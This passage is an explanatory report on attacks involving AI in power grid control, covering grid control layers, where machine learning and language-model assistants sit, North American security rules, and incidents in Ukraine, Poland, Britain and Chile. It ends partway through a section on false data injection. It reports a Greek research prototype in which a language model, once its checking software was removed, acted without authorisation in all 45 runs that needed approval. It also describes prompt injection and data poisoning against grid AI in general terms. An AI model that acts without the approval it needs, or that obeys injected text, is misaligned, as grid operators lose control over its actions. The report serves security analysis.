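# Attacks on AI in Power Grid Control: What the Evidence Shows

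## How power grids are controlled and where AI is used

A power grid is the network of power stations, high-voltage transmission lines, substations and local distribution lines that carries electricity from generators to customers. Grid operators run it from control rooms, using software that gathers measurements, works out the condition of the network and sends instructions to equipment. Part of that software is now artificial intelligence (AI), mostly machine learning, in which a program learns its rules from data instead of following equations written by an engineer. Some utilities were already using neural networks to forecast demand in the 1990s. Since then, researchers have trained programs to set voltages and reroute power, and language models, the technology behind chatbots, have begun to appear as assistants to control-room staff.

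"An AI attack on the grid" can mean three different events, which news coverage often confuses. The first is an attack on AI that helps control a grid, such as altering a forecasting model's training records so that it underestimates tomorrow's peak demand. The second is an attack on conventional controls, such as logging in with a stolen password and opening circuit breakers, which involves no AI. The third is an attack carried out with AI's help, such as using a language model to find a vulnerability in a utility's computer network. The equipment that fails in such an attack may contain no AI. Evidence about one kind of attack does not apply to the others. For example, a blackout caused with stolen passwords shows that grids are vulnerable, but it is not evidence about whether a trained model is easier to fool than the software it replaced. Some cases overlap. A false measurement can mislead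 both a conventional calculation and the AI that uses its result, and investigators then have to work out which decision went wrong and whether the AI made it worse.

In this report, a grid controller is software or equipment that decides or carries out actions on a power grid, such as switching a line or changing a generator's output. A learned controller is one that gets its rule for acting from training on data or simulation. It works in closed loop if equipment carries out its decisions automatically, and in an advisory role if a person decides what to do.

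### Why supply and demand must balance

Power lines store almost no energy. Whatever customers draw at a given instant, generators and batteries must supply in the same instant, and any shortfall comes at first out of the motion of the heavy rotors spinning in power stations. The rotors slow down, and the frequency of the alternating current (60 hertz in North America, 50 in Europe) falls with them. Just after a loss of supply, the frequency changes at roughly

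df/dt = −f₀ · ΔP / (2 · H · S)

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP the missing power, S the total rating of the spinning machines, and H their inertia constant, meaning the number of seconds for which their stored energy of rotation could supply their full rating.

Suppose a grid has 50 gigawatts of machines running with an H of 4 seconds, and a 1-gigawatt power station disconnects. The frequency starts to fall by 60 × 1 / (2 × 4 × 50) = 0.15 hertz each second. In Texas, automatic relays begin to cut off customers at 59.3 hertz. If no other generator responded, the frequency would fall from 60 hertz to that level in under five seconds, well before control room operators could work out what had happened. Solar panels and batteries add no spinning mass, so H shrinks as they replace older plants, and the frequency falls faster unless operators program the batteries to respond very quickly.

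The grid therefore has layers of control that work at different speeds. Protection relays act first. Each relay measures the current and voltage at one spot and trips a breaker when they match the pattern of a short circuit, typically within about a tenth of a second and without input from the control room. Automatic controls come next. Governors on generators admit more steam or water within seconds of a frequency drop, and a central program called automatic generation control adjusts selected plants every few seconds to bring the frequency back to target. Human operators work over minutes, hours and days, switching lines, calling on reserves, and deciding which power stations to start for the next day.

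These speeds limit what an attacker gains by corrupting an AI. Staff have hours to notice odd advice if the AI is helping to plan tomorrow's plant schedule, but may have only seconds if it sets voltages in closed loop. In either case, the relays keep working because they act on their own local measurements, regardless of what the control-room software computes. They offer only partial protection, though, because they protect equipment rather than customers' supply. When a relay disconnects an overloaded line, that line's power shifts to neighbouring lines, which may then overload as well.

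### From a measurement to an action

When a line carries 480 megawatts out of a substation, instrument transformers scale its current and voltage down to levels that electronics can tolerate. A small industrial computer on the site, called a remote terminal unit, converts them into a digital reading. Every few seconds, the control centre collects that reading over a telecommunications link, along with signals that show which circuit breakers are open. A system in which a central computer gathers readings from remote sites and sends commands back is called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition).

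The reading then enters the energy management system, a suite of programs in the control centre. One program builds an up-to-date map of the grid from the breaker signals and stored records of which substations each line joins, its electrical properties and how much power it can safely carry. Another then fits a state estimate to the imperfect measurements, giving the operator a picture of voltages and flows. If the meter at the far end of our line reports 465 megawatts and losses can explain only 5 of the missing 15 megawatts, the estimator calculates the values that best fit all the meters in the area. A statistical test called bad-data detection flags readings that still do not fit.

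The software next simulates the loss of each major line or generator in turn. Suppose it finds that if a parallel line failed, our line would have to carry 620 megawatts, above its limit of 600. Dispatch software can then lower the flow by moving generation from one plant to another, or an operator who sees the alarm can switch a line. SCADA sends the command to equipment in the field, which responds, and the next reading, a few seconds later, reflects the change.

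Each program on this path uses the output of the one before it with little checking, so an early error can affect many later steps. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), describes such errors. ERCOT manages 90% of the state's electric load, and its main dispatch program, security-constrained economic dispatch (SCED), finds the cheapest set of generator outputs the lines can carry. The white paper attributes most anomalies in market prices to erroneous input data for SCED and says some issues could go undetected for more than six months. It doesn't attribute these errors to attackers, and they concern prices rather than damaged equipment. But they suggest that wrong data can remain in a dispatch system for a long time if its effects are small enough.

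### Where AI sits on this path, and what an attacker could corrupt

Forecasting is the oldest and most common use of AI in power grids. Models use past demand, weather and the calendar to predict how much power customers will draw, or how much wind and solar will supply. ERCOT runs two forecasting tools, one for the charge remaining in the batteries on its grid and one for large flexible loads, which are big consumers that can change their draw at will. Both tools forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps, and they update every hour. They average the forecasts from seven types of model, including decision trees and support vector regression. A neural network supplies an additional forecast in some extreme weather.

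An attacker could target the records that forecasting models train on, or the live readings and weather feeds they use afterwards. Averaging the forecasts of several models reduces the effect of an error in one of them. If one of seven models is wrong by 70 megawatts and the rest are right, the average is off by 10. Averaging probably helps much less against corrupted data, because models that learn from the same records can all shift in the same direction. A bad forecast causes harm only if someone acts on it, for example by starting too few power stations, and the reserves also fall short.

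Learned controllers sit closer to the equipment. Most are trained with reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error in a simulator. At each step t, the controller receives the state of the grid sₜ (voltages, flows, switch positions), chooses an action aₜ and receives a numerical reward rₜ. Training adjusts its rule for choosing actions to maximise the expected value of Σ γᵗ rₜ, where γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count a little less. For voltage control, the reward might subtract points whenever a voltage strays more than 5% from normal. For line switching, it might subtract points for overloads. Switching can relieve a congested line without burning extra fuel, but choosing which lines to switch is hard because the options multiply. Twenty lines that can each be open or closed give more than a million combinations, from which a trained rule can pick one in milliseconds.

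An attacker could change the measurements that make up sₜ, so that the controller chooses actions suited to false grid conditions. Someone with earlier access could corrupt the network records on which the simulator is based, and the controller would then train on an inaccurate simulation of the grid. An attacker could also target the file that holds the trained model, or the ordinary software that carries its decisions to the equipment. An intruder who controls that software can issue false actions without touching the AI, so this is an attack on conventional controls even though a learned controller is present.

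Some AI turns raw measurements into information used to make decisions. *AI for Transmission Operations and Planning* (Tuohy, 2025) presents work from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the industry's research body, on a neural network that estimates the grid's state from a small number of high-speed sensors. The network learns from saved results of the conventional state estimator. This creates a security risk, because if false measurements had distorted those results, the network would learn the distortion as normal. A second network predicts from simulations how close the grid is to losing stability. Neither network uses an explicit model of the lines, so a utility would need some other way to check whether their output obeys the laws of circuits.

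Distributed energy resources (DER) are small generators, batteries and controllable loads spread across a network, such as rooftop solar. A company called an aggregator may control thousands of them from one platform, often using conventional optimisation with machine-learned forecasts of prices and sunshine. The devices report over the internet or mobile networks from sites that the utility does not guard. An attacker could falsify those reports, falsify the price and weather feeds, or take over the platform itself. The platform is the most valuable target because an attacker could use it to move thousands of devices together, which would affect the grid far more than moving a single battery.

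Utilities also use AI to detect faults and attacks. A detector learns what network traffic or electrical waveforms normally look like and raises an alarm when new data deviates from that pattern. An attacker could feed it slightly abnormal data during training so that it learns to treat such data as normal, or design an attack that stays within the learned limits. Saman Zonouz, who leads a Georgia Tech laboratory that studies attacks on physical control systems, describes AI as "both a shield and a target for the grid" in Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026). In several studies, the laboratory tricked AI systems with false or manipulated data, and Zonouz says attackers could also get in through the software that AI depends on.

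Language-model assistants, some of which can call other programs, add a new kind of input: text such as operating procedures, alarm messages, maintenance logs and the operator's questions. Attackers can place instructions in this text that the model may follow, a technique called prompt injection. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes a research prototype for the Greek transmission grid. It runs on a network twin, a computer model of the grid that predicts the effects of an action. The language model can only choose from a list of approved analysis tools and fill in their settings. Separate software checks each request, runs the calculation, and inserts every number the operator sees. The operator must approve any tool that has effects outside the conversation before it runs. The prototype's twelve families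 of hostile test input arrive through the operator's requests, the measurement data that the tools return, and failures of the supporting services.

When Mylonas and colleagues removed the checking software, the same model went ahead without authorisation in all 45 runs that required approval. Human control over the outcome therefore depended on the surrounding software, not on any restraint in the model. An assistant that a utility calls advisory stays advisory only while that software works, and an attacker who can disable the software or forge an approval can turn the assistant into a closed-loop system.

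### What operators had in service by 2026

Public documents describe a fair number of AI tools on real grids, but very few that control equipment. The table compares five of the AI tools with SCED, the conventional program that does most of this control in Texas.

| System | Method | Role | Equipment it controls | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery charge forecaster, ERCOT | Machine learning, average of seven model types | Advisory | None; forecasts each battery and the total | ERCOT |
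| Large flexible load forecaster, ERCOT | Machine learning, average of seven model types | Advisory | None | ERCOT |
| Price anomaly detector, ERCOT (in development in August 2025) | Statistical tests and machine learning | Advisory | None; checks dispatch inputs and prices | ERCOT |
| AWARE, Southern California Edison | Machine learning | Advisory | None; flags unusual waveforms | T&D World |
| VoltWrite, Dairyland Power Cooperative | Generative language model | Advisory | None; supports staff such as field inspectors | Stewart and colleagues |
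| SCED, ERCOT | Conventional optimisation | Largely closed loop | Output of generators and batteries, in a market of about 1,250 generating units | ERCOT |

AWARE looks for faint distortions in electrical waveforms that may reveal stressed equipment before it fails, according to the trade magazine T&D World (2025). The utility had started the project two years earlier. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a white paper from Idaho National Laboratory (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), repeats Dairyland's description of VoltWrite as a secure in-house model. Dairyland also sells VoltWrite as a service to other rural cooperatives. A private model keeps utility data away from public chatbots, but a shared one gives an attacker a single target with many customers.

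ERCOT's white paper is the most useful of these documents because it separates what the operator does with AI from the much longer list of what it might do. Across the industry, it lists reinforcement learning as a possible tool for controlling voltage and frequency, managing congested lines and recovering from blackouts. Its shorter list of potential applications at ERCOT is mainly forecasting and anomaly detection, plus faster calculations of whether the grid could survive a failure. Language models might one day recommend emergency steps to operators, including which customers to disconnect. The paper describes adoption as slow, partly because engineers cannot see why a model recommends what it does.

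None of these documents describes a learned controller that switches transmission lines or sets transmission voltages in closed loop, but a utility could still have one. Battery owners and aggregators seem most likely to run trained models with little human involvement, and they publish little about how their software decides. Research on language-model assistants is consistent with the utilities' documents. Mylonas and colleagues compared seven earlier systems. GridMind worked on standard test networks and X-GridAgent on a synthetic Texas grid. eGridGPT, an assistant from the US national laboratory NREL, connected to a digital twin of a transmission grid. In its published description, people validate its outputs, but there is no compulsory approval step. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) also found a gap between what real operations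 require and the benchmarks researchers use to test AI agents.

Examples of AI use in power grids are easier to find than counts of the utilities using it. Utility Dive (2026), a trade publication, lists current uses of deep learning, including demand and weather forecasting, tree-trimming plans, demand response and the aggregation of distributed resources, but the list does not show how many utilities use it for each purpose or how much they rely on it. Jeremy Renshaw, who directs EPRI's work on AI, told Utility Dive that executives who doubted AI five years ago now use it in innovative projects, but this is an informed impression, not a survey. Stewart and colleagues write that grid operators already use AI to isolate faults, which does involve switching. They cite an article by Plexigrid, a company that sells grid software.

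New York's utility regulators warned of a "growing dependency" on AI in September 2026, Utility Dive reported. The state then ordered 12 electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations by 16 November and to disclose how they govern it, according to *New York Utility AI Inventory Order*, an article by the security consultancy Ampyx Cyber. Such a list may be hard to write. Stewart and colleagues distinguish utilities that build their own AI from those that buy products with AI already inside or install devices that contain it, such as smart meters. Smaller utilities mostly buy, and a buyer may not know which of a product's functions rely on a trained model.

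### How North American security rules bear on AI

In the United States, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) drafts reliability standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them and helps enforce them. NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (NERC CIP) standards cover computer systems that monitor or control the bulk electric system, broadly the equipment connected at 100 kilovolts or more. They classify these systems as high, medium or low impact and set the fewest requirements for low-impact systems. They mostly don't cover local distribution lines.

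The standards contain no rule for or against AI, as Tom Alrich, a consultant who writes about them, points out in Energy Central's *Why not let AI operate the power grid?*. But their strictest requirements apply to any system whose loss or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes. A learned controller that opens breakers clearly meets that test. A language model that advises an authorised operator does not, on Alrich's reading, because the operator decides whether to act on the advice. CIP-004, the standard on personnel and access, also makes direct control by AI harder, because it requires people to pass a background check and take training before they get electronic access to protected systems, and software can do neither.

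Alrich wants to keep it that way. Alrich argues that people accept a risky technology when they can assess the risk beforehand and the supplier can fix what goes wrong. On this view, a large language model meets neither condition, because nobody can inspect how it reaches an answer and a repair may only suppress one form of a fault. The reasoning is sound up to a point, but it requires complete certainty, which no existing control provides. Protection relays also misoperate, and the industry tracks how often. The argument also doesn't apply to a small voltage controller or a demand forecaster, which engineers can test over the whole range of conditions they expect. It is weakest on operators. Alrich grants that advice becomes dangerous if people follow it blindly, but treats such people as rare. During an emergency, with alarms sounding and two minutes to decide, operators may ordinarily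 follow the recommendation on the screen, and bad advice could then affect the grid well within 15 minutes.

FERC's 2026 CIP audits found that AI-based tools were increasingly embedded in networks subject to CIP. *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, Ampyx Cyber's summary of the lessons FERC staff published in October, reports that companies generally kept these tools under control but differed in how they handled the tools' access to protected systems and information. The audits covered only several companies and their details are not public, so the finding shows that such tools are present, but not how many there are or what they do.

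CIP-010 requires a company to record the approved configuration of each protected system and to authorise changes to it. A supplier can change how an AI tool behaves by updating the model behind it, and Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns that this may leave the recorded configuration unchanged, so the utility never reviews the update. An attacker who gained access to the supplier could exploit the same gap. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* discusses how to decide which updates should reopen an approval already given. The consultancy sells compliance advice and has an interest in the answer, but the gap follows from how the standard works.

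Other rules limit where AI can run. Many large models run in the cloud, in rented data centres, but ERCOT notes that NERC may have to revise its definitions before protected control systems can move there. Information about those systems can go to the cloud under conditions. Mejia's *Grid Transformation*, an article from the body that monitors compliance in Texas, identifies the parts of CIP-004 and CIP-011 that apply. An assistant that reads detailed network diagrams on a supplier's servers may well fall under both. FERC (2026) backed changes in March that let companies use virtualisation, which means running several separate computers as software on one machine. This should make modern software easier to host inside a control centre. *CISA's AI Guidance to Power Plants* (Wills) summarises federal guidance on AI for plant staff, which is to understand the AI, consider whether to use it,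 establish governance, and build in oversight and failsafes.

Together, the rules discourage closed-loop AI in large control centres but restrict it much less at smaller utilities and plants. Stewart and colleagues observe that smaller utilities, which are more lightly regulated, adopted cloud services quickly and have likely done the same with AI. Texas RE's *CIP Roadmap* reports that NERC's January 2026 review of the standards found the grid increasingly depends on low-impact systems, which include many solar, wind and battery plants. According to Ampyx Cyber, the 2026 audits found affiliates and outside firms controlling several companies' generation from a single point. Each company had rated itself low impact, although their combined generation met the criteria for medium impact. If learned controllers spread first among battery and solar plants, they may be used where the fewest rules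 apply and where one platform controls many sites.

### Why the number of systems matters to the evidence

A technology with no recorded successful attacks may be hard to attack, or hardly anyone may use it. Suppose successful attacks happen at an average rate of λ per system per year. The chance of seeing none over n system-years is then e^(−λn). That chance is 5% when λ ≈ 3/n, which is the upper limit on the attack rate at the usual 95% confidence. The limit is higher when fewer systems are in use, so a clean record is then weaker evidence that the technology is hard to attack.

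If ten learned controllers ran in closed loop for two years without a successful attack, those 20 system-years would still be consistent with a true rate as high as 0.15 successful attacks per controller per year, or about one every seven years. If ten thousand forecasting tools also ran for two years without a successful attack, the upper limit would be 0.00015, a thousand times lower. These system counts are hypothetical because nobody has published real ones, but public documents suggest that the number of closed-loop learned controllers on transmission grids is much closer to ten than to ten thousand.

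The calculation also makes the record look more reassuring than it is, because it assumes that someone notices every successful attack and that the rate of such attacks stays constant. The rate could rise, since attackers have little reason to study a controller until it runs something important. Years of safe forecasting don't show that AI control is safe either, because a forecast passes through reserves, schedules and people before it affects any equipment. By contrast, conventional controls such as SCADA systems and relays have run on nearly every large grid for decades, so their record of incidents is long enough to learn from.

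## What incident reports and security scans show

The first blackout publicly traced to a cyberattack struck Ukraine in December 2015. Intruders took over workstations at regional power companies and opened circuit breakers through the operators' control software. ThaiCERT's *Sandworm Hackers Target Polish Power Plants Using DynoWiper Malware* (2026), a bulletin from Thailand's cyber response team, reports that the blackout affected more than 230,000 people. In December 2016, a second attack cut power in Kyiv using Industroyer, malware that can send commands to substation equipment without an intruder directing it. ESET's *DynoWiper update*, an analysis by a Slovak security company, attributes both outages to Sandworm, a hacking group usually identified with Unit 74455 of Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU. In April 2022, Ukrainian responders stopped an attack that used a newer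 version of Industroyer.

These attacks targeted conventional controls. Industroyer was automated, but it followed instructions programmers wrote in advance and did not learn from data, so it does not count as AI.

To compare later incidents, it helps to know what the attackers reached in each one, what physically changed, who confirmed it, and whether AI was present, a target or a tool. Few public accounts cover all of this, and the fullest come from Poland.

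### Thirty wind and solar farms in Poland

On 29 December 2025, during freezing weather and snowstorms, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, two combined heat and power plants, and a manufacturing company. CERT Polska, one of Poland's national incident response teams, investigated and published its first account, the *Energy Sector Incident Report*, a month later. The report covers every target except the smaller heat and power plant. It compares the attacks to arson because the attackers set out to destroy and did not try to extort money.

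Each farm feeds its power into the grid through a substation that normally has no staff. The local distribution company monitors and controls the site from a distance through a remote terminal unit. The attackers entered through internet-facing firewalls that also handled remote logins and required only a password. They then reached the terminal units, which still had their factory-set passwords, and destroyed the software on them. They also disabled the converters that link older equipment to the network and, at some sites, the computers that display the substation's condition.

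The distribution companies lost their readings from the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating because wind turbines and solar inverters have their own controls and can run without a terminal unit. Poland's transmission operator saw no effect on grid stability. According to CERT Polska, the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation, but losing all 30 farms at once would still not have destabilised the system in that period. That conclusion may not hold on a mild, windy day with few conventional power stations running, when the same farms would supply a larger share of demand and the grid would have less inertia to slow a fall in frequency.

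In two cases the attackers also disabled protection relays by deleting files the devices needed to run, so the relays shut down and could not restart. A short circuit on the equipment they protected would probably have lasted longer, until another relay cleared it. Relays work independently of the control room, but that does not protect them from an attacker who can reach them directly. According to CERT Polska, the manufacturer's recommended set-up would have blocked the route the attackers used.

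None of the equipment in this account is a learned controller. The report doesn't say whether the distribution companies used AI elsewhere, for example to forecast wind output. Any forecasting model or state estimator that used readings from these farms would have lost them, though missing readings can be easier to notice than false ones.

The destruction was partly automated. At individual substations, the attack disabled devices in the order of their network addresses, and if one attempt failed, it did not continue to the later addresses in that part of the network. This suggests a simple script, because an AI agent or an attentive person would presumably have skipped the failed attempt and tried the next device.

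How the attackers got into so many sites is less certain. CERT Polska notes that companies in the industry often reuse accounts and passwords across sites, so one stolen account could have given them access to many firewalls. Some of the firewalls had also run for long periods with known flaws. The attackers reset every firewall the team analysed, and investigators could not recover complete logs from any of them.

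The attack was unusual because it hit many sites. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* calls it the first major coordinated attack on distributed energy resources at scale. Dragos, a US industrial security company, had handled earlier incidents at renewable plants, but those involved single sites or opportunistic break-ins.

### The two heat and power plants

The larger plant supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Intruders were already inside its network between March and July 2025, looking for machines with "scada" in their names, and in July they copied the database of the organisation's user accounts. Intruders were active again late in the year, but CERT Polska could not fully confirm that they were the same people.

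On 29 December the attackers tried to run a wiper, a program that destroys files, across the plant's computers. Security software had placed decoy files on those machines. When the wiper began to alter them, the software raised an alarm and halted it on more than 100 machines. The attackers tried a modified version later that day, which also failed, but they did destroy data on disks attached to at least one server. ESET has an interest in the story because its product was protecting the machines, but it found that its samples of the wiper attacked only ordinary computers, not industrial equipment. The intrusion had lasted months and included a search for control systems, but there is no public evidence that it affected the machinery that makes heat.

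The smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, fared worse. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, attackers stopped its steam turbine and process-water treatment system at about seven in the morning. Operators reacted quickly, the outage was short, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), a summary dated 8 August, says nobody had publicly disclosed the event before.

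The turbine stoppage was nearly recorded as an accident. Maintenance was under way, so the plant assumed that a contractor's engineers had made a mistake, and it reported the stoppage for information only. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew what else had happened that day. The team spent more than three months investigating, working backwards from the stopped turbine.

The attackers reached the heat and power plant through a wind farm. They broke into the wind farm's firewall, moved to a mobile router, and from there entered a private mobile network that the distribution company used to communicate with its remote sites. Any device on that network could contact any other, including a controller at the plant. The attackers spent about a week exploring the plant's systems before they stopped anything. CERT Polska knows of no earlier real attack by this route. It found that the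 same configuration is common in Poland and believes it is widespread in other countries.

There is less evidence about the final step than about the route the attackers took. Plant staff told investigators that the attackers had stopped the industrial controllers and locked them with a password. To restore the turbine, operators reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from saved copies, which shortened the outage but erased the logs. The attackers were still in the network when recovery began at about half past seven, and they stayed until after ten. They then wrecked the controller they had used to get in. The surviving traffic records show them changing the settings of ten network devices fast enough to suggest automation, but the report does not mention AI as either a target or a tool.

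Some official summaries of the Polish attacks do not fit these findings. In mid-January, the Polish government's *Poland stops cyberattacks on energy infrastructure* (2026) said that attackers had targeted two heat and power plants and that there had been no blackout "or other negative consequences". The stopped turbine and the ruined equipment at the wind and solar farms were negative consequences, though they did not affect customers. In July, the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* said that the attack had failed but could have left 500,000 people without electricity. CERT Polska's reports do not support that number for electricity. Their figure of nearly half a million refers to customers who get heat from the larger plant. Ormiston's *EU-UK sanctions target Russia over Europe-wide 'vast cyber campaign'* (2026) also describes the danger as a loss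 of heating, which would be serious in a Polish winter.

### Who attacked Poland

Investigators agree that the attackers were linked to Russia but disagree about which part of the Russian state they worked for. CERT Polska compared the servers and hijacked routers used in the attack with those of known groups and found a large overlap with a group that Cisco calls Static Tundra and others call Berserk Bear or Dragonfly. In 2025, the FBI had linked that group to Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. On 13 July 2026, the UK blamed Centre 16 for the attack, and the European Union, in *Cyber / Russia*, accused the unit of sabotaging Polish infrastructure, including heat and power plants.

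ESET attributes the wiper to Sandworm, the GRU group, with medium confidence. Its analysts saw similarities to a wiper Sandworm had used in Ukraine, both in the code and in how the attackers spread it through a network. Dragos' *ELECTRUM* attributes the attack with moderate confidence to the group it calls ELECTRUM, which overlaps with Sandworm.

These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because they rest on different evidence. ESET examined the wiper and could not see how the attackers first got in. It says that another group may have gained access and then handed over to Sandworm, as it had seen happen in Ukraine in 2025. CERT Polska examined the infrastructure, and thought the wiper's resemblance to Sandworm's earlier tools was too weak to support an attribution. It found Static Tundra's infrastructure in both the break-in and the destructive stage, including the connections used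 to deploy the wiper, which makes a clean handover less plausible. This does not establish who wrote the wiper, and CERT Polska does not rule out that Sandworm took part.

### A British generator and a Chilean solar plant

The Telegraph reported in August 2026 that hackers linked to Iran had shut down a British power plant for four days in July. The government acknowledged "an incident impacting a small-scale energy generator" but denied any risk to the wider energy system, according to the Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026). CPO Magazine reported that a spokesperson called the generator "tiny" for a power plant.

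That reply confirms much less than the headlines claimed, since it doesn't name the generator, give the length of the outage or blame Iran. Paganini (2026), in *UK Power Plant Disabled for Four Days by Iran-Linked Hackers*, nevertheless called the incident the first confirmed attack of its kind. SecurityWeek (2026) observed that other newspapers had largely relied on the Telegraph's account and that official sources such as the National Cyber Security Centre had provided almost no information. The other newspapers' reports therefore add little independent confirmation. It is not known what the attackers reached inside the plant or whether any AI was involved.

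The outage came at about the same time as a coordinated attack on more than 30 community water utilities in the United States, according to Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026). Paganini reports that the utilities were in 12 states. Water utilities are not part of the grid, but this attack hit many small targets, as did the campaign against Polish wind and solar farms. Small operators often use similar equipment and have few security staff, so attackers may be able to use the same method against many of them.

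The longest outage of 2026 among these cases is in northern Chile. At about 1:10 p.m. on 27 August, a control centre asked for the forced disconnection of the Huatacondo solar plant after detecting an intrusion, according to 24 Horas' *Ciberataque mantiene desconectado hace casi tres meses al parque fotovoltaico Huatacondo* (2026). The plant's 103 megawatts of solar panels and its battery, which can deliver 98 megawatts and store 312 megawatt-hours, were still offline on 18 November. If the panels average about 30% of their full output, a plausible figure for the Atacama Desert, the plant lost roughly 60 gigawatt-hours of generation in those 83 days.

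On this account, the plant's operators asked for the disconnection as a precaution, and the attackers did not switch the plant off. The length of the outage is therefore a poor measure of what the attackers achieved. It may reflect the time needed to rebuild the plant's systems and persuade everyone that they are clean. Almost the reverse happened at the Polish farms, where the operators lost control but generation continued.

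The cause is also uncertain. Diario Financiero's *Coordinador Eléctrico registró ciberataque en planta solar Huatacondo* (2026) reported that Chile's grid coordinator had recorded a cyberattack. Schock (2026), in *Chile*, an article on a German home-technology site, notes that officials have not confirmed the cause. Both can be true, because a coordinator can log the reason a control centre gives without investigating it. 24 Horas reported that a substation and two thermal power plants elsewhere in Chile also lost remote supervision and control on the same day. A shared supplier or communications link would explain the coincidence, but the article does not identify one.

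A large battery could plausibly have a learned controller, but Huatacondo's was still being commissioned when the attack happened and had not formally begun operating. 24 Horas mentions no AI at the site.

### AI as the attackers' tool

The best evidence of AI in any of these attacks comes from the Polish manufacturer, which has no connection with the grid. The attackers chose it opportunistically and struck it on the same day as the energy sites. They used a separate wiper there, which CERT Polska named LazyWiper. CERT Polska believes a language model wrote most of it. The function that overwrites files is structured and laid out differently from the rest of the script and contains nonsensical comments that a human programmer would be unlikely to write.

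This is an inference from style, and CERT Polska calls it only probable. If it is right, the model did not help the attackers much. The function overwrites only about two-thirds of each file, apparently to save time, but does it so inefficiently that overwriting the whole file would have been faster. One clumsy script from 2025 does not show what attackers can do with the much stronger models of late 2026. The script's lack of distinctive features may have helped the attackers, because investigators could not use it to identify who made it.

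US agencies warned in August 2026 about AI-generated scripts aimed at industrial controllers, the type of device that the attackers stopped at the smaller Polish plant. Public summaries differ on whether the warning describes attacks or mainly reconnaissance, in which intruders map a network and find out which devices respond. If the scripts only carried out reconnaissance, the warning shows that attackers are using AI to prepare, but not that a script has stopped a machine. Reconnaissance still deserves attention because the attackers in Poland spent a week on it before the turbine stopped.

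### What exposure scans and disclosed flaws add

Incident reports cover only attacks that someone noticed and reported. Security researchers can look for weaknesses before attackers exploit them, by scanning the internet for systems that respond or examining products for flaws. A Dutch investigation in 2026 found exposed wind and solar systems in 35 European countries. In 2025, the security company Forescout disclosed 46 flaws in solar equipment under the name *SUN:DOWN*. The flaws affected products from the manufacturers Sungrow, Growatt and SMA, and some were in the cloud services that manage inverters, the devices that turn a solar panel's direct current into alternating current for the grid.

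A security scan can show that a system responds, but not whether anyone has broken into it. The system may have a strong password, or it may only display a plant's output and have no means of changing it. Even a successful break-in may have little physical effect. Attackers got deep into at least 30 of the Polish farms, and generation continued at all of them. Those 30 outcomes are closer to one observation than to 30 separate demonstrations that renewable plants are resilient, because the same attackers used similar methods on the same day. If they had chosen to stop the turbines, most of the outcomes might have changed together.

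The Polish cases also show that internet scans can miss a danger. Every compromised farm had a remote-access system that was visible from the internet, so a thorough scan could have found them all in advance. But the smaller heat and power plant would have looked safe. CERT Polska concluded that the controller the attackers used to get in had not been reachable from the internet. The attackers got to it through the private mobile network, which an internet scan cannot reach.

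A single flaw in a supplier's cloud service may expose thousands of inverters at once, as a flaw in an aggregator's platform would, but the supplier can fix it once for every customer. When the flaw is in the inverters themselves, owners may have to install an update on each one, and many never will.

### No confirmed attack on an AI grid controller

The table applies the same questions to each grid incident, and to the Polish manufacturer because of its wiper.

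| Incident | What attackers reached | Physical effect | Confirmation | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 and 2016 | Control software and substation equipment | Blackouts | Widely documented, including by ESET | None known |
| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Terminal units, some relays and display computers | Remote control lost; generation continued | CERT Polska | None described |
| Larger Polish heat and power plant, 2025 | Internal computers and servers | None reported | CERT Polska | None described |
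| Smaller Polish heat and power plant, 2025 | Industrial controllers | Turbine stopped briefly; supplies continued | CERT Polska | None described |
| Polish manufacturer, 2025 | Company computers | None on the grid | CERT Polska | Wiper probably written with a language model |
| British generator, 2026 | Unknown | Reportedly offline for four days | Government confirmed only an incident | Unknown |
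| Huatacondo, Chile, 2026 | Plant systems; details unknown | Solar plant and battery disconnected | Cause not officially confirmed | None described |

As of 5 December 2026, no attack on an AI grid controller appears in either CERT Polska report, ESET's analysis, the EU and UK statements on Poland, or the 24 Horas article on Huatacondo. A search of incident databases would be broader. The AI Incident Database collects harms involving AI, and MITRE ATLAS catalogues attacks on AI systems, so either could include a case that these documents leave out.

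Reports of this kind might also miss such an attack. They mostly describe the devices that broke and the route the attackers took, and include little about software elsewhere that used data from those devices. To show that false data had misled a learned controller, investigators would need a record of what the controller received and what it decided. At the Polish sites, attackers and operators between them erased many of the logs on equipment much simpler than a learned controller.

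The documented attacks suggest why nobody has needed to fool an AI. The attackers in Poland got direct access to equipment through shared or factory-set passwords, logins without two-factor authentication and a badly configured private network. They could then stop a turbine without misleading any software about the state of the grid. Corrupting a model's data would become more attractive if utilities closed those direct routes but left their AI's measurements, forecasts and weather feeds less well protected.

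## Why false measurements can mislead a controller unnoticed

An attacker who can't reach equipment directly may still be able to change the measurements that a grid controller acts on. Power engineers call this false data injection. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) proved in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* that an attacker who knows the network can get errors of any size past bad-data detection, which engineers had long relied on to catch almost any large error.

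### What the test measures

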